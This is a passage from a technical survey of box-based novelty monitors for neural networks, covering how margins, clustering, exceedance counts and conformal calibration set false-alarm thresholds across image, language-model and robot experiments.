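Wu and colleagues tested 12 values of τ from 1 down to 0.01 in their 480 monitors for digits, using 10,000 images of digits and 10,000 of clothing. At the output layer, for which they report detailed results, the number of accepted digits changed only when τ was very small, usually below 0.1. At larger values, the monitors raised few false alarms but missed many of the clothing images, so most settings were too coarse. Shrinking the boxes could always increase the number of detections.

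The best value of τ differed between classes, and for the digits 3, 5, 6 and 9, performance did not depend on τ. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend a separate τ for each class and layer, and show that this gives a higher F1 score (which combines precision and recall) than one value for all. Some gain is to be expected if the same images are used to choose the values and to score them, because choosing separately still allows the same value everywhere.

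The output layer has only 10 neurons, which explains why splitting the training data so finely caused few false alarms on ordinary digits. With 6,000 vectors per class, the upper limit on false alarms, 2d/(m + 1), reaches 10% only when each class is split into about 30 equal clusters. For a layer of 512 neurons, the limit exceeds 10% even with a single box per class. The finding that τ can safely be lowered to about 0.1 should therefore not be applied to wide layers.

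### Widening the boxes

Henzinger and colleagues also studied enlarging every side of a box by the same factor. For each vector, they computed the factor by which the box must grow to include it. This factor is the scaled distance defined earlier, measured from the centre of the box. It is the largest ratio, over all neurons, of the vector's distance from the centre to the box's half-width.

In the toy network, the box [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39] has centre (0.02, 0.33) and half-widths 0.02 and 0.06. The vector (0.05, 0.40) is 0.03/0.02 = 1.5 half-widths from the centre on the first neuron and 0.07/0.06 ≈ 1.2 on the second, so the box must grow by 50% to include it. Computing the larger ratio once for each image is enough to plot both error rates for every box size.

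On a network trained on five of the ten digits, widening the boxes by 9% removed all false alarms. Henzinger and colleagues determined this value from the test images, so it is not a general recommendation. For traffic signs, they widened the boxes by 10% and also raised τ from 0.07 to 0.3, so the results do not show how much each change contributed.

Small clusters need much more widening than large ones. Suppose 512 independent activations are normally distributed and the target is 5% false alarms. The limits then have to be about 3.9 standard deviations from the mean. With 5,000 training examples, the largest recorded value of an activation is typically 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the box has to be widened by about 6%. With 71 examples, the largest value is typically only 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the box has to be widened by more than 60%. Splitting a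 class is still worthwhile if the clusters are much narrower than the class, because the widened boxes can then be smaller than the single box they replace.

Enlarging an interval by a percentage of its width has no effect if the width is zero. If a ReLU neuron is on for 1% of a class's inputs, there is a 49% chance that it is off for all 71 vectors in a cluster. In that case its interval stays at [0, 0] whatever the enlargement factor, and any later input that switches the neuron on triggers a warning. Cheng and colleagues add a fixed margin δ to each limit, which avoids this problem, but a suitable δ depends on the scale of each neuron.

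### A margin measured on a language model

In *LoRA-BAM*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model, a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, on medical exam questions and used a box monitor to detect questions from other subjects. The fine-tuning method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds pairs of small matrices. The first matrix of each pair compresses a layer's input, here to 32 numbers, which the monitor uses as features.

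The monitor clusters the features with k-means, draws a box around each cluster, and moves each feature's limits outwards by Δ times the feature's standard deviation within the cluster. The table gives the share of questions the monitor rejected. The medical questions are rephrased ones that the monitor should accept.

| Margin Δ | Medical, rephrased | Anatomy | Biology | Nutrition | Law | Computer science |
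|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64.4% | 84% | 95% | 95% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 45.4% | 70% | 87% | 82% | 86% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 39% | 53% | 52% | 68% | 68% |
| 1 | 9% | 22% | 34% | 39% | 55% | 54% |

Raising the margin Δ from 0.2 to 1 cut false alarms from 64.4% to 9%, but also cut detection of anatomy questions from 84% to 22%. No margin in between separates medical from anatomy questions well, as the detection rate never exceeds the false alarm rate by more than 25 percentage points. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance did better on the same model. It rejected 6% of medical questions, 24% of anatomy, 52% of biology, 81% of law and 97% of computer science. It detected fewer questions than the box monitor with Δ = 1 only on nutrition, where it rejected 35%.

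Wu, Duan and colleagues then changed the fine-tuning by giving the model pairs of questions with the same meaning and adding the distance between their feature vectors to the training loss. This teaches the model to give rephrased questions similar feature vectors.

| Margin, with the added loss | Medical, rephrased | Anatomy | Biology | Nutrition | Law | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
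| 0.2 | 77% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 1 | 40% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Set to accept 95% of calibration questions | 3% | 55% | 58% | 91% | 95% | 84% |

At the same Δ, the monitor now rejects more medical questions (40% instead of 9% at Δ = 1), probably because the clusters became tighter and one standard deviation is a smaller distance than before. Comparing the two models at equal Δ is therefore misleading.

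The added loss clearly improves detection at similar false-alarm rates. With it, the monitor detects more questions from every subject at a 40% false-alarm rate than the original did at 45.4%. At a stricter setting, it detects 55% of anatomy questions with 3% false alarms, while the original detected 22% with 9%. At that setting, it also detects more questions than the Mahalanobis detector on the retrained model in every subject but law, where the two are almost equal, and raises fewer false alarms (3% against 7%).

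The evidence comes from one small model, few random seeds and 100 questions for each outside subject. With so few questions, the true figure behind the 55% could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 65%. But the comparison suggests that changing the features can help more than adjusting the boxes around them.

Lukina and colleagues arrived at a similar idea for images. They retrain a classifier on a weighted sum of its usual classification loss, L_N, and the scaled distance between each feature vector and its cluster centre, L_d:

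L = αβL_d + (1 − α)L_N.

The factor β puts the two losses on the same scale. The weight α is 0 when the network's current accuracy is at or below a floor set by the user, so training optimizes only for classification. Above that floor, α rises to 0.9 at perfect accuracy. They report significantly better detection with no loss of classification accuracy.

### Counting exceedances instead of forbidding them

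The last column of the cluster table suggests a different solution, which is to judge novelty by how many intervals a vector falls outside. If an ordinary member of a 71-vector cluster falls outside 14 of 512 intervals on average, a single exceedance is no evidence of novelty, but 40 would be.

The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues includes an early monitor of this kind, by Hashemi and colleagues. It gives each neuron an interval of a few standard deviations around its mean and warns only when more than a set number of neurons leave their intervals. Yahiaoui and colleagues apply the idea to boxes around clusters. For each cluster of the predicted class, they count the neurons whose values fall outside its box, and they use the smallest count as the score.

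Suppose that the 512 neurons are independent. The number of neurons outside their intervals on an ordinary input then has a mean of 14.2 and a standard deviation of 3.7, and a monitor that allows up to 20 flags about 5% of ordinary inputs. If a novel input doubles each neuron's chance of leaving its interval, the mean rises to 28, and the monitor detects 94% of such inputs. A yes-or-no test on the same boxes, which flags an input if even one neuron is outside its interval, would flag practically every input, ordinary or novel.

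Correlation between neurons weakens this effect considerably. If the neurons form 64 groups of eight that always act together, the number of deviating neurons changes in steps of eight. A monitor that tolerates four deviating groups flags 3% of ordinary inputs and detects only 28% of novel ones.

Yahiaoui and colleagues also propose a score that adds up how far the activations lie outside their intervals. The toy box shows how the measures differ:

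| Feature vector | Exceedance count | Total distance outside | Widening factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.05, 0.40) | 2 | 0.02 | 1.5 |
| (0.03, 0) | 1 | 0.27 | 5.5 |
| (0.38, 0.51) | 2 | 0.46 | 18 |

The count ranks (0.05, 0.40) as more suspicious than (0.03, 0), although (0.05, 0.40) lies just outside the box. Both distances reverse this order. One advantage of the count is that it does not depend on the neurons' units. Yahiaoui and colleagues report that the total distance typically performs slightly better, but in their ResNet experiments the count had the higher AUROC in five of eight comparisons.

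Both scores can also account for the network's uncertainty. The aggregated version computes a score for every class and averages them, weighted by the probabilities the network assigns. If the network gives cat 60% and dog 40%, and the exceedance counts are 10 for cat and 30 for dog, the aggregated score is 18.

### Clustering on one set of features and boxing another

To keep clustering manageable, Yahiaoui and colleagues group the training images by fewer features than they monitor. For convolutional networks, they cluster on the activation fractions alone, then build each cluster's box on all the summaries and the penultimate layer. With two layers of 512 channels, they cluster on 1,024 numbers and build each box on 3,584. For fully connected networks, they cluster on-off patterns by Hamming distance.

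A space of 1,024 dimensions is still large, so the clustering method matters too. They use hierarchical clustering with complete linkage, which merges clusters based on the distance between their two farthest vectors. This prevents long, thin clusters. It also limits the size of the boxes, since no side can be longer than the largest distance within the cluster, at least for the features used in clustering.

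The number of clusters per class is the square root of the number of training images in that class, rounded down. Each class therefore has 70 clusters of about 71 images in CIFAR-10, and 22 clusters of about 23 images in CIFAR-100. By the rank argument, an ordinary image falls outside, on average, up to 3% of its own cluster's intervals in CIFAR-10 (about 100 of 3,584) and up to 8% in CIFAR-100 (about 300).

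Yahiaoui and colleagues varied both the number of clusters and the method:

- With complete linkage, more clusters improved detection on CIFAR-10 for both near and far inputs. On CIFAR-100, they slightly worsened the detection of near inputs.
- With single linkage, the number of clusters made almost no difference.
- Average linkage, which uses the mean distance between two clusters' vectors, usually came between the two.
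- k-means did worse than complete linkage.

They attribute the decline on CIFAR-100 to noisy interval limits in small clusters, which fits the rank calculation. They explain the k-means result by saying that Euclidean distances become less informative in high dimensions. This is plausible, but the experiment does not test it, because k-means and complete linkage also favour clusters of different shapes.

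The choice of clustering features mattered little. Across four options, AUROC varied by at most 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 points on CIFAR-100.

The next table gives AUROC values on ResNets for the plain and aggregated exceedance counts and for the best of the other detectors in the same comparison.

| Training data and novel inputs | Count | Aggregated count | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
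| CIFAR-10, far | 94.5% | 94.5% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 88.0% | 88.7% | 82.9% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes, far | 91.5% | 94.8% | 94.0% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes, far | 91.8% | 95.1% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, near | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 77.5% | 80.0% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes, near | 79.9% | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes, near | 75.5% | 78.6% | 81.4% |

The aggregated count is best in four of the eight rows and close to the best in most of the others. Its clearest lead is for far inputs on CIFAR-100. Aggregation makes little difference on CIFAR-10, where the network is usually sure of its answer, but adds about three points or more on ImageNet. On two transformer networks trained on ImageNet, the aggregated count detected near inputs better than every other detector, with AUROCs of 82.3% and 83.0%.

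These are good results for such a simple method, but the task remains hard. The aggregated count has an FPR95 of 58% for near inputs on CIFAR-100. This means that a monitor that catches 95% of these inputs would also flag 58% of ordinary images, by the definition in the benchmark that Yahiaoui and colleagues use.

None of these figures isolates the benefit of a score over a yes-or-no test on the same boxes. Lukina and colleagues come closer with their distance-based monitor. They started with networks trained on about half the classes, and a person labelled the inputs that the monitor flagged. Precision, the share of warnings that were correct, was 81% for the distance monitor and 60% for plain boxes on digits, and 75% and 61% on CIFAR-10. On traffic signs, plain boxes did slightly better, at 70% against 67%. Only the distance monitor could adjust its thresholds using the labels, so the score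 accounts for only part of the difference. Precision also leaves out the novel inputs that each monitor missed.

### What is lost when membership becomes a score

A recorded input has a plain exceedance count of zero, so the monitor never flags it. The part of the original guarantee that covers warnings, which Cheng and colleagues call the "sure guarantee", therefore still holds.

Other scores can exceed the threshold even for recorded inputs. In the aggregated version, if the network assigns a recorded cat image a 40% probability of being a dog, the image's score also includes 40% of its dog score, which may push it over the threshold. Lukina and colleagues measure distance from the cluster's mean, which may not be the middle of the box. Suppose a neuron's recorded activations are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.25 and the half-width is 0.5, so the activation of 1 has a scaled distance of 1.5.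 This exceeds the default threshold of 1, so the monitor flags that recorded input.

The greater loss concerns inputs the monitor accepts. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) combined a monitor with a safety proof, as described earlier, for a network developed by Audi that computes where a car should drive next. The paper proved that for any feature vector within the recorded bounds, the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. The proof relies on the monitor to flag every vector outside those bounds.

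A monitor that allows 20 exceedances accepts vectors that the proof does not cover, and those 20 activations can be arbitrarily large. Extending the proof to everything the monitor accepts would require checking every choice of 20 unrestricted neurons out of 512, about 4 × 10³⁵ cases if each is handled separately. The property may well fail in some of them.

Distance scores are easier to reconcile with a proof. A limit on the widening factor defines a larger box, and a limit on the total distance outside the box defines a bounded set with flat sides, which the solver that Cheng, Huang and colleagues used can represent. Either way, the proof has to hold on a larger set. Even the tight box was often too coarse for them, and they sometimes had to add limits on the difference between neighbouring neurons before they could prove anything useful.

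## Choosing the setting without knowing the novel inputs

An engineer has to set the margin, the number of clusters and the permitted exceedance count before the monitor receives its first novel input. The engineer can easily estimate the false-alarm rate by running the monitor on held-out ordinary inputs and counting the warnings. Estimating the miss rate requires novel inputs, and the engineer can collect only the kinds that someone has thought of.

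No general guarantee can make up for not knowing the novel inputs. Any useful monitor accepts some feature vectors, and if the novel inputs produce only such vectors, it misses them all. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) shows that learning guarantees for novelty detection cannot hold for all distributions, so they need assumptions about which novel inputs can occur.

Such assumptions are reasonable when engineers know the hazard in advance. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) controls the miss rate of a camera alarm, which is possible because engineers can photograph fires beforehand. A monitor for unknown objects has no such examples. Engineers can invent novel inputs, for example by generating random noise or altering training images, but *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) points out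 that the method of generating them is then another setting to choose.

Published results can make choosing a setting look easier than it is. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that some earlier studies tuned their detectors directly on test samples, which can make the results too optimistic. The paper itself tunes on novel classes that are different from the novel classes used for testing, which is closer to an engineer's real position.

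### Setting the threshold by rank

For false alarms there is a simple procedure, split conformal calibration. It needs a score that is higher for more unusual inputs, such as the exceedance count or the factor by which a box must grow to include the vector. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe a version that amounts to four steps:

1. Build the monitor from the training data and fix everything except the threshold.
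2. Compute the scores of m held-out ordinary inputs that the network classifies correctly.
3. Choose a target false-alarm rate α, round α(m + 1) down to a whole number ℓ, and use the ℓ-th largest score as the threshold.
4. In operation, warn when an input's score exceeds the threshold.

With 1,000 held-out inputs and a target of 5%, α(m + 1) is 50.05, so the threshold is the 50th-largest score. If the score is the widening factor and the 50th-largest value is 1.08, the engineer widens every side of the box by 8%.

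A new ordinary input triggers a warning with probability at most α, provided that it is exchangeable with the held-out inputs. This follows from the same rank argument as for a tight box. The new score is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 ranks, and the monitor warns only if the score is among the ℓ highest.

This guarantee does not depend on the number of neurons, because the score reduces all the activations to one number. An engineer can therefore meet any false-alarm target on a layer of any width, given enough held-out data. But on a wide layer, the threshold may have to be so high that the monitor misses most novel inputs.

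Tied scores can make the actual warning rate lower than the target. Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 held-out inputs have an exceedance count of 3 or more, and another 90 have a count of 2. The 50th-largest count is 2, so the monitor warns only when the count exceeds 2, and it flags about 3% of ordinary inputs instead of 5%.

Hennhöfer and colleagues express the same rule as a p-value, which is

(1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as the new one) / (m + 1).

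The monitor warns when the p-value is at most α. With m held-out inputs, the p-value can never be smaller than 1/(m + 1), so an α of 5% needs at least 19 held-out inputs, 1% needs 99, and 0.1% needs 999. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a study of failure monitors for robots, had only five calibration runs on real robots, too few to set a 10% threshold.

### How many held-out inputs are enough?

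The guarantee holds on average over the held-out sets an engineer might have collected. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) object that this may not satisfy someone who has only one. If there are no ties, the false-alarm rate varies between held-out sets according to a Beta(ℓ, m + 1 − ℓ) distribution. The table gives the rate that one held-out set in 20 would exceed, calculated from this distribution.

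| Held-out inputs | Target 5% | Target 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 6.2% | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 5.4% | 1.2% |

*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses the same distribution to find a stricter threshold that meets the target with a chosen confidence. With 1,000 held-out inputs, setting the threshold at the 50th-largest score keeps the rate below 5% only about half the time. Setting it at the 39th-largest does so with 95% confidence and lowers the average rate to 3.9%.

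A tight box has no threshold to set, but it can still be tested on held-out inputs. As derived earlier, if N independent inputs trigger no warning, the false-alarm rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 inputs with no warnings. If five inputs in 1,000 trigger a warning, the observed rate is 0.5% and the upper bound is about 1%.

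These calculations assume that the inputs are independent, and near-copies are not. Dario and colleagues divided their landing images by runway, because a random split would have put almost identical images on both sides. Their validation set has 1,458 images but only five runways. For anything that varies mainly between runways, the set is closer to a sample of five, and five inputs without a warning only show that the warning rate is below 45%.

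The guarantee also averages over classes. If a monitor flags every image of a rare sign that makes up 1% of the inputs, the overall false-alarm rate rises by only one percentage point. A separate threshold for each class would prevent this, but leaves less held-out data for setting each one. For example, the 12,630 test images of German traffic signs average about 294 per class.

### Why the held-out inputs must be new

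Calibrating the threshold on the inputs used to build the boxes gives a meaningless estimate of the false-alarm rate. Every one of those inputs has an exceedance count of zero, so the threshold would be zero and the estimated rate 0%. In the earlier calculation with 512 independent neurons and 1,000 recorded vectors, a box with this threshold flags 64% of new ordinary inputs.

Inputs that only trained the network are less misleading, but overfitting can make their scores too low, and so also the threshold.

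A less obvious way to reuse data is to compare many layers and cluster settings on the held-out set, then calibrate the best combination on the same set. That combination probably did well partly by chance, so its false-alarm rate will tend to be higher on new data. An engineer can avoid this by choosing the settings on one part of the held-out data and calibrating on another.

When data are scarce, Hennhöfer and colleagues suggest dividing them into, for example, ten parts. The engineer builds the monitor ten times, each time leaving out a different part and then scoring it with that monitor. Every input is then used for both building and calibration, but the exact guarantee of the split procedure no longer applies. For a box monitor, this solves the problem of reused records, but it does not solve the problem of an overfitted network unless the engineer also retrains the network each time.

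### From error rates to warnings

When novel inputs are rare, nearly all of a monitor's warnings can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose one input in 1,000 is novel, and a monitor detects 90% of novel inputs with 5% false alarms. Among 100,000 inputs, it detects 90 of the 100 novel ones and flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary ones, so 1.8% of its warnings are genuine. For half of them to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09% with no loss of detection. Confirming that rate would take about 3,300 held-out inputs without a warning.

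Cameras make the problem worse because they produce so many inputs. At 30 frames a second, a 1% false-alarm rate means 18 false alarms a minute. These often come in bursts, since consecutive frames are similar.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the share of warnings that are false instead of the share of ordinary inputs flagged. It sorts the p-values of a batch of M inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/M, and flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that, on average, at most a share α of the warnings are false, even though all the p-values depend on the same held-out set.

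This procedure needs much more held-out data. With α = 10%, it can pick out a single novel input from a batch of 1,000 only if that input's p-value is at most 0.0001, which requires at least 9,999 held-out inputs. It also can't flag anything until the whole batch is available, so it suits a nightly review of recorded images better than a moving car. There are versions for inputs that arrive one at a time, but Hennhöfer and colleagues note that they are more conservative.

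How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what a warning triggers. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) calculated the acceptable rate for simulated robot arms that stop and restart their task after a warning. They assumed that each restart carries a penalty equal to ten times the running time of a typical successful attempt. Between 11% and 14% of attempts failed. Even an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately would lower the total penalty only if its false-alarm rate stayed below a limit of 2.0% to 3.3%. For a real monitor that tracked whether the arm was still moving, the limit was 1.0% on one of the two robot controllers, but the actual false-alarm rate was 7.3%.

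The limit on false alarms would be higher if failures were more common or restarts less disruptive. A 5% false-alarm target is therefore only a convention until someone has compared the harm of a needless warning with the benefit of a correct one.

### Tuning on one kind of novelty and testing on another

*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that chooses a monitor's settings automatically. The user states an objective, such as detecting as many blurred images as possible while accepting at least 70% of ordinary ones. The tool tries settings at random, on a grid or by following the gradient of the objective, and scores each on a validation set containing the kind of novelty the user chose. It then tests the best setting on separate images with many kinds of novelty.

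In one experiment, Azeem and colleagues tuned four monitors on a digit network to detect CIFAR-10 photographs while accepting at least 70% of digits. One of these, the Gaussian monitor, is the early exceedance-counting monitor by Hashemi and colleagues. Two others, Energy and ODIN, use the network's outputs. The table gives the share of images that each monitor flagged.

| Images | Gaussian | Box | Energy | ODIN |
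|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits (false alarms) | 29% | 9% | 3% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (tuning target) | 99% | 0% | 17% | 2% |
| Japanese characters | 91% | 1% | 31% | 15% |
| Digits with inverted colours | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits with random noise | 29% | 9% | 8% | 19% |
| Blurred digits | 20% | 10% | 6% | 18% |

The Gaussian monitor detected nearly all the photographs and also did well on Japanese characters and inverted digits. But it flagged noisy digits only as often as clean ones, and blurred digits even less often. An engineer who had tested it only on photographs would have expected it to detect 99% of novel inputs.

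The box monitor failed even on its tuning target, but this is weak evidence against boxes. The search was random and may have missed better settings, such as the smaller clusters that improved detection for Wu and colleagues. The four monitors also had very different false-alarm rates, so their detection rates are hard to compare directly.

When Azeem and colleagues tuned the monitors on Japanese characters instead, the ranking changed. The energy monitor beat the Gaussian monitor on noisy, blurred and rotated digits, and the box monitor was the best of the four on most distorted digits. The Gaussian monitor was worse at detecting noise than after tuning on photographs. The novel inputs used for tuning therefore affect both a monitor's settings and which monitor looks best.

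In the tutorial, Cheng and colleagues criticise their own demonstration because they tested a digit network on only one kind of novel input, images of clothing. A better test would tune the monitor on some kinds of novel input and report results separately for each of the others. Even then, the monitor could do worse than its worst reported result on a kind nobody tried.

### Thresholds that did not transfer

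Exchangeability fails when the inputs in operation differ from the held-out ones. *RESCUE* gives an example, though its monitor is a small network rather than a box, trained to predict failures from the hidden activations of a robot's controller. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set the monitor's threshold for 5% false alarms on validation data, but on tasks they had held out, the false-alarm rate averaged 26.5% over three runs.

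The simpler monitor that tracked the arm's movement had the same 5% target and reached about 7%. But its test used new attempts at familiar tasks, so the result does not show how well the threshold would transfer to new tasks. The trained monitor's 26.5% is uncertain because each run held out only three tasks.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports more encouraging results from robotics. Scores on successful attempts looked similar for familiar and unfamiliar tasks, and the paper concludes that thresholds seem to transfer well in practice. How much a threshold drifts evidently depends on the score and on how different the new tasks are.

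Dario and colleagues' runway experiment shows the same problem with a box monitor. They built the boxes from clean images and then added random noise to the test images. Dividing their figures by the number of images that the network got right or wrong gives these rejection rates:

| Test images | Rejected, network right | Rejected, network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 8% | 20% |
| Light noise | 17% | 12% |
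| Medium noise | 37% | 6% |
| Heavy noise | 46% | 6% |

With noise, the monitor became more likely to reject a correct result than a wrong one. One probable reason is that it checks the activations for each runway the network reports. If noise hides the runway and the network reports nothing, the monitor has no vector to check.

A detector can behave differently on different hardware. Azeem and colleagues ran a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance on a GPU and a CPU, whose calculations differed by at most about one millionth. Its AUROC for detecting photographs was 100% on the GPU and 46% on the CPU, because the routine that estimates covariances greatly amplified the difference. A box uses no covariances, so a difference this small would barely move its limits.

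If only the mix of ordinary inputs changes, the engineer can reweight the held-out scores. Suppose 10% of the held-out images show rain, but 40% of the images seen in operation do. Each rainy held-out image gets a weight of 4, and each dry one gets a weight of 2/3. Hennhöfer and colleagues stress that this works only for conditions present in the held-out data. If none of the held-out images show snow, reweighting cannot correct for snow in operation.

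The engineer can also update the threshold during operation. In simulations, *Streaming Failure Forecasting* kept the false alarm rate between 8.2% and 8.9% this way, while a fixed threshold gave 8.2% to 23.2%, depending on the set of tasks. But when several changes occurred at once, the false alarm rate was 19% to 37% even with updating.

Updating the threshold only after successful attempts was important. When the researchers updated it after every attempt, the failures raised the threshold, and the share of failing attempts that triggered a warning fell from 94% to 29%. For a novelty monitor, this means someone has to confirm that an input is ordinary before adding its score to the calibration data.

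Engineers can use the p-values to detect that conditions have changed. One method described by Hennhöfer and colleagues starts with a running product of 1 and multiplies it by 0.5/√p after each input. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, while one of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. If each p-value is valid given all earlier ones, the probability that the product ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, so a product that high is strong evidence of change. P-values from video usually don't meet this validity condition because neighbouring frames are similar.

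### A sure statement or a probability?

These failures support an argument that Cheng and colleagues made in the 2018 paper. They wrote that in autonomous driving, the test data will very probably differ from what the car encounters on the road, so any claim about probabilities is hard to certify. They preferred their guarantee about the record, which is certain and holds for any distribution of inputs.

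The tutorial also objects to assuming a particular distribution. An interval of three standard deviations on either side of the mean contains 99.7% of activations if they follow a bell curve. Cheng and colleagues recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. But it guarantees only that the interval contains at least 89% of activations, and raising that to 99.7% would take about 18 standard deviations on either side. A monitor with intervals that wide would miss most novel inputs. Calibration by rank avoids both the bell-curve assumption and such wide intervals, but it assumes exchangeability.

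The sure guarantee still holds when conditions change because it is so weak. Since it also holds for monitors that warn almost always or never, it bounds neither the false-alarm rate nor the miss rate. Cheng and colleagues needed statistics to choose a useful monitor. They set the Hamming distance using a validation set that they expected to have the same distribution as the data in operation.

An engineer can have both guarantees by calibrating a box's widening factor by rank and never letting it fall below 1. The box then contains every recorded vector, so the sure guarantee still holds, and the average false-alarm rate stays within the target as long as exchangeability holds. If conditions change, only the guarantee about the recorded vectors holds. Neither guarantee limits misses, and widening the box to meet the false-alarm target can only add to them.
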